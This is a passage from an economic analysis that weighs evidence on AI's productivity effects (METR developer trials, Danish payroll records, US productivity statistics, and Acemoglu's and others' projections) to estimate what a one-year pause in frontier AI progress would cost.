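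The survey's median respondent put the value multiplier at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. METR was measuring a slowdown in March 2025, although the 16 developers it studied worked in a setting where AI had unusually little to offer.

### More code, but less extra software

Results also depend on what researchers measure. In a review published in November, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 different measures of developers' productivity and related outcomes, while a single study typically used five. In the largest recent datasets, which cover work from the first lines of code to the finished product, the gains shrink as the work nears completion.

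Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied the records of 718 companies up to March 2026. They compared companies that adopted AI coding tools early with others that adopted them later or not at all. Assistants that suggest code raised the number of pull requests by 5 percent, though this could have been due to chance. Agents raised the number of pull requests by 23 percent and the number of lines of code by 30 percent. Yet companies did not complete significantly more of the tasks on their lists, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 percent for agents. Chen and Stratton found no sign that the tasks had become longer.

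They trace the gap to code review. With agents, reviews took longer and reviewers asked for changes more often. *Vibe Coding* describes similar figures from the analytics company Faros AI, in which review time and bugs per developer grew several times faster than individual output across 22,000 developers.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) comes closer to comparing generations of AI. The researchers matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and tracked their work after they adopted new tools. Commits, or saved changes to code, rose by 40 percent with tools that complete lines, by a cumulative 140 percent once developers also had interactive agents, and by a cumulative 180 percent with autonomous agents. Moving from line completion to interactive agents raised commits by about 70 percent, and moving on to autonomous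 agents raised them by another 17 percent.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article about the study, reports that the 180 percent increase in coding activity led to only 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases. App stores received more new apps, but total app use did not rise. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. An elasticity this far below 1 means that extra AI work is a poor replacement for human work, so the human work of reviewing, testing and deciding what to build limits the final output.

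These bottlenecks could either lower or raise the economic cost of a pause. If human review limits how much software gets finished, a model that writes code faster adds little. But if next year's model could review code reliably, it might let firms use gains that today's models have created but review is holding back. The researchers expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks eventually, which would make the dependence share larger than the current output figures suggest.

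### The tests

The early trials and METR's first one are good evidence of cause and effect because they used random assignment. In METR's second trial, developers' choices about what to submit partly undid that advantage. The two large studies of output assume that adopters' output would otherwise have followed the same trend as that of the people or companies they were compared with. None of these studies covers the whole economy or shows how fast AI would catch up after a pause.

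The change in results between METR's two trials appears to measure how much the models improved. A task that would take 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it in early 2025 and 82 minutes for the returning developers less than a year later. That implies a 45 percent rise in output per hour with AI. If the two estimates are treated as independent, their uncertainty allows a rise of anywhere from about 5 to 100 percent.

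Better models probably account for some of this rise, since an agent must make fewer mistakes to work alone for long stretches. But the developers also had new tools and more practice, only 10 of the original 16 returned, and they chose which tasks to submit. Tools and skills would keep improving during the reference pause, so the 45 percent cannot be the yearly value of frontier progress. To separate the causes, METR would have to give the same developers the 2026 tools running an early-2025 model.

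If the value of technical work rises from 2 to 2.5 times its level without AI, as forecast in the survey, the same work will cost 20 percent less. Peng and colleagues put the earnings of Americans in computer and mathematical occupations at about 2 percent of GDP in 2021. By Hulten's theorem, the gain is roughly 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.4 percent of GDP, which is $120 billion in a $30 trillion economy. If half of that gain requires new models, a one-year delay to that year's progress would cost about $60 billion.

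This estimate rests on workers' guesses about their own future productivity and on an assumed dependence share that no trial has measured. It also leaves out any effect on AI research itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate does, however, put a dollar value on a year of improvement. Applying the 56 percent saving from the web-server trial to the same occupations would give about $335 billion, but that figure would value a tool that developers would keep during the pause.

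## Danish payroll records and national statistics

If AI saves as much time as experiments and surveys suggest, it should eventually affect pay, employment and national output. Denmark is a good place to look for these effects because its tax authorities record everyone's earnings, hours and occupation each month, and the national statistics office can link those records to survey answers.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

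In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) studied 11 occupations in which chatbots can speed up at least some of the work, including accountants, software developers, journalists, office clerks and teachers. They invited 115,000 workers to each of two surveys, in late 2023 and late 2024, and about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces completed each one. By the second survey, 43 percent of workers had employers who encouraged them to use chatbots, and about 6 percent had employers who forbade it.

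People who use chatbots earn more than people who don't, but they may have earned more before chatbots existed. The researchers therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's pay changed:

effect = growth in users' pay − growth in non-users' pay

Suppose chatbot users earned 110 when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and 121 two years later, while non-users went from 100 to 110. Pay grew by 10 percent in both groups, so the estimated effect of chatbots is zero. Comparing only the groups' final pay, or only users' pay before and after, would suggest that chatbots raise pay by 10 percent. If users had reached 122.1 instead, their pay would have grown by 11 percent and the estimate would be 1 percent.

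The method assumes that without chatbots, both groups' pay would have grown at the same rate. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the two groups' pay was already growing at different rates before November 2022.

The 2025 version of the study used records up to June 2024. It found no effect on earnings or hours and ruled out an average effect above 1 percent. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a new version of the study, extends the records to December 2024 and rules out effects above 2 percent. Its estimates still centre on zero, so the looser limit does not mean that an effect had begun to appear.

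In the newer data, users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more than similar non-users, and other users earned about 4 percent more. Both gaps existed before ChatGPT, when users' pay was already growing slightly faster. The 2 percent limit comes from estimates that correct for this faster growth.

An average of zero could still include large gains for the people who use AI most. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such gains among daily users, people who had started by 2023, people who said they saved more than an hour a day, and people whose employers provided both a chatbot and training. They found no detectable rise in pay in any of these groups or in any of the 11 occupations, although the estimates for single occupations are much less precise. Encouraging chatbot use changed the total hours worked at a workplace by at most 2 percent, if at all.

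Comparing users with non-users cannot detect an effect that is the same for both groups. If chatbots made marketing work cheaper everywhere, all marketers' pay might fall equally, leaving no difference between users and non-users. The researchers think any such effect was small. In the survey, 99.5 percent of non-users said chatbots had not changed their earnings, and the 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark held steady at about 20 percent.

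### What did change

Chatbot users reported saving 2.8 percent of their working time on average, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. This is far below the 15 percent or more found in experiments on some of the same occupations, partly because the experiments covered the jobs in which chatbots help most. Savings were larger in workplaces that encouraged chatbots, provided their own and trained people to use them, where 19 percent of workers said they saved over an hour a day.

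Eighty-five percent of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent took longer breaks. About 17 percent of users whose employers promoted chatbots had taken on new kinds of work because of them, compared with about 8 percent of users whose employers had not.

Some of this new work offsets part of the time that chatbots save. About 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI output or making sure that people used AI properly. Many teachers reported that they now had to detect homework written by AI, and 10 percent of teachers who had never used a chatbot said that chatbots had given them extra work.

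The only clear change in the official records was in who moved between occupations. By December 2024, chatbot users' hours in their latest occupation had grown more than non-users' had, by about 4 percent of a full-time job. Earnings of users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but there were too few of these users to noticeably change average earnings. Chatbots may have helped them into better jobs, for instance by supplying knowledge they lacked. Or the job change may have come first, if people in new jobs find chatbots especially useful.

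### How productivity can rise without pay

Pay data measure only the part of a productivity gain that workers receive, which can be much less than the whole. In the 2025 version of their paper, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3 to 7 percent of workers' productivity gains reached their earnings. If a worker becomes 2.8 percent more productive and 7 percent of that gain reaches the worker, pay rises by about 0.2 percent. A study that can rule out only effects above 1 or 2 percent would not detect that increase.

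Employers may keep the rest as profit, or competition may force them to lower prices. Workers may also produce better reports or lessons for the same pay, or use the time saved to work at an easier pace. Some may accept unchanged pay because the tool makes the job more pleasant. Higher profits and lower prices would still appear in inflation-adjusted GDP. Statisticians would probably miss some of the improvement in quality, and GDP does not count an easier working day.

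The researchers could not tell which of these happened because their financial data on firms ended in 2022, so they did not measure output or profit. Some of the reported time savings may also be imaginary, as they were for the developers in METR's first trial. The Danish results are therefore strong evidence that chatbots had not transformed pay or employment by the end of 2024, but only weak evidence about productivity.

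### Young workers

American payroll data are more worrying. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They rank occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed two fifths of occupations fell by about 11 percent after November 2022, while in the other three fifths it grew by about 10 percent. For every 100 young workers they started with, the most exposed occupations ended with 89, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had grown as fast as the others.

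The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, so there is no sign of widespread job losses.

The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), they argue that interest rates do not explain it well, and the gap remains when they exclude technology firms. But it shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Part of the gap also predates ChatGPT. aleximas describes work by Frank and colleagues, who found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations was already rising in early 2022.

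Denmark had a similar decline, with young workers' share of all employment in the exposed occupations falling by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from about 8 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard found that young workers' share of employment changed in the same way at workplaces that encouraged chatbots as at those that didn't. The largest effect their data allow is a third of a point at the 43 percent of workplaces that encouraged chatbots, which they calculate would explain only 0.14 points of the decline.

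That is good evidence against the simplest story, in which firms buy a chatbot and stop hiring graduates, but it isn't conclusive. Firms that have not yet adopted AI may be hiring less because they expect to adopt it, and comparing adopters with other firms would miss this. The Danish records also end in 2024, and the American gap has widened since. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, whose work aleximas also summarises, did find fewer junior workers at American firms that adopted AI. But they identified adopters by looking for job advertisements seeking people to integrate AI, and it is unclear how closely these match the use of ordinary chatbots.

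A fall in hiring matters less to the cost of a pause than it may seem, because fewer young workers in jobs exposed to AI would mean higher productivity only if firms produced as much without them.

### What executives report

The Danish study lacked data on firms' output, which firms themselves can observe. aleximas summarises a survey in which Yotzov and colleagues questioned nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of their firms used AI, yet more than 80 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years.

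Baslandze and colleagues surveyed American executives, whose answers implied gains of 0.4 to 0.8 percent for 2025. They found that the executives believed AI had helped more than their firms' revenue showed. The extra revenue may come later, or the executives may be too optimistic.

Aldasoro and colleagues found a larger effect in Europe. They used surveys of more than 12,000 firms between 2019 and 2024 and estimated that adopting AI raises labour productivity by 4 percent. Firms that adopted it also paid higher wages, unlike in Denmark. To separate the effect of AI from the other advantages of firms that adopt it, the researchers matched European firms with similar American ones. Much of their data predates ChatGPT, so the 4 percent estimate is weak evidence about the effect of language models in particular.

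### Output per hour in the United States

By March 2026, aleximas had concluded that the gains were starting to appear in national statistics. That month the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) showed that output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.8 percent higher than a year earlier. Brynjolfsson had estimated in the Financial Times that productivity grew 2.7 percent in 2025, almost double the previous decade's average. Jason Furman, an economist who had been sceptical, came to agree that AI might be contributing.

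The figures have since become less impressive. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* gives the Bureau of Labor Statistics' revised numbers for the end of 2025. The bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the most recent figure. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the annualised rate for the same quarter, which is how much productivity would grow in a year if it kept up that quarter's pace.

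| Quarter | Annualised rate | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025, first estimate | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025, revised | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 2.1% |

The numbers for the third quarter of 2025 are from The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years*. As the table shows, annualised rates vary too much to support any conclusion about AI, and even the yearly figures change by several tenths of a percentage point when the bureau revises them.

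Furman calculated that productivity grew by an average of 2.2 percent a year between the end of 2019 and the end of 2025. Apart from the dotcom years, that is the fastest sustained growth since 1973, but it is about average for the period since the Second World War. Half of the six years Furman measured came before ChatGPT's release. Growth in the latest year was 2.1 percent, no faster than the six-year average, so the figures show no acceleration that could be attributed to AI. Productivity growth might have slowed without AI, but the national figures can't show whether it would have.

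National statistics also mix the benefits of using AI with spending on building it. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* points out that recent GDP growth could come from spending on AI infrastructure. Building a data centre adds to GDP before anyone uses it, although imported chips add little because GDP excludes imports. Once the data centre is running, it can also raise output per hour with little change in total factor productivity.

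A pause might lead companies to build fewer data centres, because they could not train stronger models. GDP would then be lower for a while than without a pause, but the difference would overstate the loss, since the workers, materials and electricity could go to other uses.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP counts what people pay, and most people pay little or nothing for chatbots. Someone who asks a free chatbot for help with a tax return instead of paying an adviser $200 is better off, but measured spending falls by $200. Economists use the term consumer surplus for the difference between what something is worth to its users and what they pay for it.

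Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated this surplus by asking American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for money. Each person saw one randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500. From the share who refused at each amount, the researchers worked out the average sum that users would need. In March 2026 it was $124.50. Multiplying by the number of users and by 12 months gives the yearly total:

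$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 = $172 billion

The same calculation for July 2025 gave $116 billion. The latest estimate, in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026.

A few enthusiasts account for much of this total. Half of users would have given up chatbots in March for about $11 a month, while 12 percent refused even $500. The researchers capped each valuation at $500, which makes the total too low. But people may ask for more in a hypothetical question than they would actually accept. Almost half of the respondents also used AI for work, so the total may include some benefits that already appear in productivity figures.

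The full $183 billion is the value of having chatbots at all, and people would keep them during the reference pause. The change over time is closer to what a pause would affect. Between July 2025 and March 2026 the total rose by $56 billion, partly because of new users. Without new users, it would have risen by about $31 billion, because the average valuation went up from $98 to $124.50. Better models probably explain some of that increase, along with practice and better apps. From March to July 2026 the average valuation fell slightly, and the total grew because of new users.

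### The tests

The Danish study identifies cause and effect fairly well, although nobody assigned chatbots at random. It covers occupations that account for a fifth of the country's earnings. National statistics cover the whole economy but cannot isolate AI's effect. Executives can report on their own firms, but they have to guess what would have happened without AI. None of this evidence compares better models with worse ones or shows how quickly AI would catch up after a pause.

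The Danish time savings can still give a rough sense of scale. If everyone in the 11 occupations saved 2.8 percent of their time, and those occupations made up 20 percent of the economy, the gain by Hulten's theorem would be 0.56 percent of GDP, or $168 billion in a $30 trillion economy. A pause would not remove that gain, but if new models would have added the same amount again, delaying them by a year would have a one-time cost of $168 billion.

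The executives' forecast is a better value for G because it covers gains that have not yet arrived. With a gain of 1.4 percent, a dependence share of one half and a delay of one year, the loss is 0.7 percent of a year's GDP, or $210 billion. The executives did not say how much of the gain they forecast depends on better models, so the dependence share is again a guess.

The small effects in Denmark limit how much the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 can have changed pay and hours within two years. They do not limit the possible effects of later models, which can complete whole tasks that those chatbots could only help with. They also do not settle the dependence share, because firms may have barely begun to use the chatbots, or the chatbots may have been too weak to do much of the work. Newer Danish records could help distinguish these explanations by showing whether pay and hours changed more at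 workplaces that moved to newer models than at those that kept the old ones and got better at using them.

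## Acemoglu's projection of a small gain

People who think AI is overhyped often cite a calculation by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) estimated that AI would raise American total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Goldman Sachs had forecast that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Acemoglu's estimate uses two of the experiments described earlier, on writers and support agents, together with ratings of which tasks AI could do. The estimate is the product of four numbers, so it is easy to check and redo with other numbers.

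### Hulten's theorem

The method relies on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. It links savings on single tasks to the productivity of a whole economy:

gain in TFP = Σ (task's share of GDP) × (cost saving on that task)

It makes no difference whether AI replaces the worker or helps the worker finish sooner, because only the saving counts.

When AI makes a task cheaper, prices change and firms move workers and machines around, but in a competitive economy small moves of this kind are worth almost nothing. If an hour of work were worth more in accounting than in sales, firms would already have moved people into accounting until the difference disappeared. Moving a few more hours after AI arrives therefore gains or loses little, so the direct saving is nearly the whole gain.

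This argument depends on markets being competitive. A monopolist charges more for its product than the product costs to make, so spending on it is a poor measure of the resources used to make it. Moving workers between companies can then raise or lower output by itself.

The formula is also accurate only for small changes. If AI made 60 percent of the economy's tasks 90 percent cheaper, the formula would give a gain of 54 percent. But if output costs 54 percent less to make, the same workers and machines can make more than twice as much, and firms would gain even more by doing more of the cheap tasks. Acemoglu's cost savings are so small that allowing for both effects, with the degree of substitution between tasks that he assumes elsewhere in the paper, only raises his result from 0.66 to about 0.69 percent.

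### The four inputs

Acemoglu began with task exposure, the share of work that AI could do or speed up. Eloundou and colleagues had asked GPT-4 to rate 19,265 tasks from O*NET, an American database of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 estimated whether AI could affect none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the activities in each task. The ratings allowed for software that developers might later build on language models. Acemoglu counted only the tasks that scored above one half. Weighting occupations by their total wages, he found that exposed tasks made up 20 percent of the economy.

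Not every exposed task is worth handing to AI. Svanberg and colleagues had compared costs and benefits for computer vision, which is software that interprets images, and their results implied that it would pay for itself in 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu applied this figure to all exposed tasks, including writing and programming. He concedes that the step is "not innocuous" and that he had no other source. The 23 percent also leaves out any further fall in the cost of computing. Multiplying the two shares gives the part of the economy that AI will affect within ten years:

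0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6 percent

Acemoglu assumed a saving of 27 percent on each of those tasks, the average of two studies' results. Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT cut writing time by 40 percent, and an early version of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study put the gain for support agents at 14 percent. Acemoglu ignored changes in quality. He also left out the 56 percent saving that Peng and colleagues measured with Copilot, because programming a simple web server suited Copilot unusually well.

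This calculation contains a small error. The support agents resolved 14 percent more issues per hour, so they needed only about 12 percent fewer hours for the same work. Correcting the error would lower the final result to about 0.64 percent.

Finally, firms also pay for buildings, machines and software, so a 27 percent saving on labour is a smaller saving on total costs. Labour accounts for 53.5 percent of costs in the industries where the exposed tasks are, which gives a total saving of 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4 percent. The result is then

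0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent

Spread over ten years, this is about 0.066 percentage points of extra growth a year, though Acemoglu gives the figure as 0.064.

### Hard tasks and the step to GDP

Acemoglu considers even 0.66 percent an upper limit, partly because the experiments used tasks that AI learns easily. He calls a task easy to learn if people can observe whether they succeeded and a simple rule connects their actions to the result. Examples are boiling an egg and checking the identity of someone locked out of a computer system. Working out the cause of a persistent cough is harder to learn, because there are many possible causes and no large collection of correct diagnoses for a model to learn from. The model would have to imitate what doctors usually do, so it would tend to perform about as well as an average doctor.

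To estimate how much of the exposed work is hard in this sense, Acemoglu and a research assistant sorted the verbs in the task descriptions and a sample of 500 tasks by hand. They then trained an algorithm to classify all 4,089 exposed tasks. It rated keeping equipment service records as almost certainly easy and interviewing credit card applicants as probably hard. About 73 percent of the exposed work turned out to be easy. For the rest, Acemoglu assumed a labour saving of 7 percent, half of what the support agents achieved, which is 3.7 percent of total costs:

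(0.033 × 0.144) + (0.013 × 0.037) = 0.0053, or 0.53 percent

The 7 percent is a guess, but the projected gain doesn't depend much on it. The gain would be 0.48 percent if AI saved nothing on hard tasks, and 0.66 percent again if AI saved as much on them as on easy tasks.

The distinction between easy and hard tasks is also less clear than it looks. Acemoglu mentions AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. No simple rule solves that problem, yet AlphaFold outperformed people because researchers could check its answers. A checkable result may therefore be enough for AI to do a task well, in which case some of the tasks he classifies as hard would be easy.

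GDP should rise by more than TFP, because firms invest more when their investments become more productive:

GDP gain = TFP gain + capital's share of income × growth of the capital stock

If the capital stock grows in step with GDP, the GDP gain equals the TFP gain divided by one minus capital's share. With a capital share of 43 percent, a TFP gain of 0.66 percent becomes a GDP gain of 1.16 percent, and 0.53 percent becomes 0.93 percent. Acemoglu also considers a larger investment boom, like those that followed earlier kinds of automation, and gets a GDP gain of 1.4 to 1.56 percent. People would not be better off by that full amount, because money that goes into extra investment can't be spent on consumption.

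### Better models

None of these inputs comes from a model newer than GPT-4. Acemoglu has replied to this objection in different ways over the years. Fast Company Middle East reported that he thought 0.66 percent was generous because it already assumed AI would improve. That is partly true of the exposure ratings, which covered software that did not exist yet, but the savings come from tools people had already used.

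He conceded more in July 2026, when he told the Washington Post that progress had accelerated around the turn of the year and that AI agents were much better at coding and simple cognitive tasks, according to MIT News. The same month, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him in the podcast episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (Conversations with Tyler, 2026) whether he would revise his estimate. Acemoglu answered that he would raise it "a little bit, but not radically". He said that models had advanced faster than he expected, but the applications that ordinary firms need had developed more slowly. He added that agents might speed up the development of applications too, and that he would change his view if small and medium-sized firms could buy many such products off the shelf within two or three years.

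Since the formula only multiplies, doubling any input doubles the result. Each row below changes one input and leaves the others alone.

| Changed input | Old value | New value | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.66% |
| Labour saving, with the Copilot trial included | 27% | 36% | 0.89% |
| Labour saving, if AI did all the work for nothing | 27% | 100% | 2.5% |
| Profitable share, if computer vision gets 10% cheaper each year | 23% | 30% | 0.87% |
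| Profitable share, if AI pays for itself in every exposed task | 23% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Exposed share, doubled | 20% | 40% | 1.3% |

Using newer experiments would not necessarily raise the 27 percent labour saving that Acemoglu assumed. In METR's second trial, the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, although METR thinks the true figure is higher. Even a perfect model that cost nothing to run would raise TFP by only 2.5 percent if firms used it for 4.6 percent of tasks. Better models can produce a much larger gain only if they also let firms use AI for more of their work.

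### More tasks

The 4.6 percent therefore matters more than any of the experiments, and it is the least well supported part of the calculation. The calculation counts a task as zero if AI could affect exactly half of it, even though saving half the work would be worth a lot. The 23 percent comes from computer vision, a different technology from language models. A factory that wants cameras to inspect its products may need a system trained for that purpose, whereas any office can subscribe to a chatbot. Language models may well pay for themselves in a larger share of tasks.

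Acemoglu thinks the 4.6 percent is more likely to be too high than too low. He points out that small and medium-sized firms, which adopt new technology slowly, do many of the exposed tasks. Fewer than 1.5 percent of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019. Firms also need time to reorganise, and one study he cites suggests that the gains from digital technologies may not show up for 20 years. In June he still put the share of tasks that AI would profitably automate in the near term at about 5 percent, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*.

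The 2019 figure is badly out of date. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, about 70 percent of firms in four countries used AI, though a firm can use AI without using it for much of its work. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. It also finds that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, and attributes the recent improvement in productivity to causes that predate generative AI.

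Executives expect the gains to arrive much faster than Acemoglu does. In the same survey, they forecast a productivity gain of 1.4 percent over the next three years, which is more than the 1.16 percent gain in output that Acemoglu projects over ten. Most of the executives had seen no effect so far, but if their forecast is even half right, his estimate is too low.

Cowen compared AI with computers and the internet, which raised American productivity growth by at least half a percentage point in the late 1990s. He would be shocked if AI did not do at least as much. Over ten years, half a point a year adds up to about 5 percent. If AI saved 14.4 percent per task, as Acemoglu assumes, it would have to affect about 35 percent of the economy to achieve that, instead of Acemoglu's 4.6 percent.

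Acemoglu replied that the 1990s boom followed two decades of investment, and that productivity growth from about 1980 to 2008 was not especially fast overall. He expects the decade to 2034 to look similar, with one or two very good years.

The projected gain depends heavily on which inputs an economist finds reasonable. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu and got a gain ten times as large, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. This online calculator from Acemoglu's research centre, the MIT Stone Center, lets readers change each input.

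### New products and research

The formula counts only savings on work that people already do, so whatever inputs are used, it gives no value to products or services that nobody could offer before. Acemoglu agrees that new products and services can matter more than savings. In the interview with Cowen, he said that 40 to 50 percent of the work Americans do today is related to tasks that are new since the Second World War. Electricity and the internet both raised productivity by creating new products and new kinds of work.

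Acemoglu gives three reasons for leaving new tasks out of his projection. They are hard to measure, AI companies are concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data, and better uses of AI may require new institutions and policies. He would like tools that give electricians, nurses and teachers reliable information for problems they cannot solve now. Lichtenberg reports that Acemoglu cites podcasts as an example, which greatly expanded the demand for news rather than making existing kinds of news cheaper to produce.

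The first reason justifies giving no estimate, but it doesn't mean the true value is zero. The Stanford estimate of chatbots' consumer surplus, $183 billion a year, is about 0.6 percent of a $30 trillion economy, nearly as much as the entire gain Acemoglu projects. That estimate is rough, but it suggests that what he left out is large compared with the gain he projects.

Some new products do harm, and Acemoglu tries to put a number on that. In a study of college students, users of TikTok and Instagram would have wanted an average of $53 to give up their app for a month, yet they would have paid $19 to have everyone they knew leave it, themselves included. He takes this to mean that each dollar of revenue does 36 cents of harm. He then applies that ratio to the revenue of the big social media and advertising companies plus spending on cyberattacks and security, together about 2 percent of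 American GDP:

0.02 × 0.36 = 0.0072, or 0.72 percent

A loss of that size would more than cancel the 0.66 percent gain. But for the loss to be that large, AI would have to create as much harmful business as all of these companies have now, including Google's search advertising, and do as much damage per dollar as social media does to students. Acemoglu calls the calculation very speculative and does not subtract the loss from his main result.

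He also leaves out improvements to work that machines already do, such as automated security checks on computer networks. He reasons that generative AI affects different tasks from the ones earlier software and robots took over.

Of the things the projection leaves out, research could matter most. In 2024 Acemoglu wrote that large advances in how science is done did not seem likely within ten years. He has not changed his mind much since. He told Cowen that many of the most impressive new drugs predate AI and that the companies doing interesting work on AI drug discovery do not use large language models. In economics, he saw people using AI to save labour but nobody using it to produce ideas they could not have had otherwise.

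Even a modest speedup in research would affect the result. If AI sped up research enough to add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth, TFP would be about 1 percent higher after ten years, which is more than Acemoglu's entire gain. The extra growth would also continue after the decade ended. METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before suggests that AI already speeds up at least one kind of research, although it is weak evidence of how quickly the wider economy will benefit.

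### The tests

In a social media post in August, Cottica (2026) cited the gain of 0.064 percent a year to support the view that AI is just another technology. The post did not mention a pause, but a reader could easily conclude from such a small number that a pause would cost almost nothing.

The delay rule seems to confirm this. If the whole gain depended on better models (a dependence share of 1), a one-year delay would cost 0.66 percent of one year's GDP, or 1.16 percent with the extra investment. In a $30 trillion economy, that is a one-time loss of about $200 billion to $350 billion.

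But most of this gain does not depend on better models. The savings come from existing tools, and the ten years are mainly the time firms take to adopt them. The ratings did allow for better software, but developers could keep building software on existing models during the reference pause. The dependence share for Acemoglu's 0.66 percent is therefore probably close to zero, and so is the cost of delaying it.

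Acemoglu's calculation leaves out most of what better models might add, including a much wider range of tasks, new products and faster research, so it does not show whether a pause would be cheap or expensive. It passes only one of the four tests, the one about covering the whole economy. Its evidence of cause and effect is good for the savings, which come from experiments, but not for the 4.6 percent, which comes from GPT-4's ratings and a study of computer vision. It does not address catching up after a pause.

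Acemoglu's other opinions are more relevant to the cost of a pause than his estimate is. He told Lichtenberg that really large gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. If he is right, a pause would delay almost all of those gains for as long as it delayed AGI. But he doubts that AGI is close, and he complains that pursuing it through large language models uses energy and resources that could go to more specialised tools. Companies could probably build many of those tools without training a model stronger than today's. Someone who shares all of these opinions has reason to think that a pause would cost little, but that conclusion depends on a judgment about where AI is heading and does not follow from the 0.66 percent estimate.

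## Larger projections from the same formula

Other economists have used much the same formula as Acemoglu and projected gains 2 to almost 30 times as large as his 0.66 percent. The projections differ partly because some measure TFP and others labour productivity. They differ mostly because of four inputs: how much work AI can do, how much of that work firms give it, how much it saves on each task, and whether the remaining tasks become bottlenecks.

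### The projections

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, made the smallest of these projections in September 2025. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon estimates that generative AI will make American output 1.5 percent higher by 2035, almost 3 percent higher by 2055 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. The projected boost to annual growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in 2032, then shrinks as firms run out of new places to use AI.

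*Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), a paper for the OECD, projects ten years ahead. Its main estimates are 0.25 to 0.6 points of extra TFP growth a year, or 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. A later version raises the TFP estimate to 0.3 to 0.9 points, according to the abstract quoted in *奇跡か伝説か*, a Japanese blog post (himaginary, 2025). *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) projects 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity growth for countries such as the United States and Britain.

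Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own inputs into Acemoglu's formula and estimated that AI would add 0.68 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years, with a range from 0.07 to 1.24. They also estimated the gain by assuming that AI would raise productivity as much as earlier technologies did. This gives 1.3 extra points a year if AI matches electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 if it matches computers in America around 2000.

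The best-known figure comes from Goldman Sachs. In March 2023 Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues estimated that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for ten years, and eventually raise world GDP by 7 percent. The 7 percent is hard to reconcile with the report's estimate of 1.4 points a year for all the countries it covers, which would add up to about 15 percent in ten years.

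Goldman Sachs' economists thought the 1.5 points too uncertain to include in their forecasts, although people often call it a forecast. The bank's later *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* forecasts a much smaller effect, with AI adding 0.4 points to American growth by 2034.

Anthropic published the largest estimate in November 2025, after analysing 100,000 conversations between users and its model Claude. It calculated that current models could add 1.8 points a year to American labour productivity growth over ten years, or 1.1 points a year to TFP growth.

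The totals below are simply ten times the yearly figure, except for Acemoglu's and Arnon's, which they calculated directly.

| Projection | Measure | Extra points a year | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | 0.07 | 0.66% in ten years |
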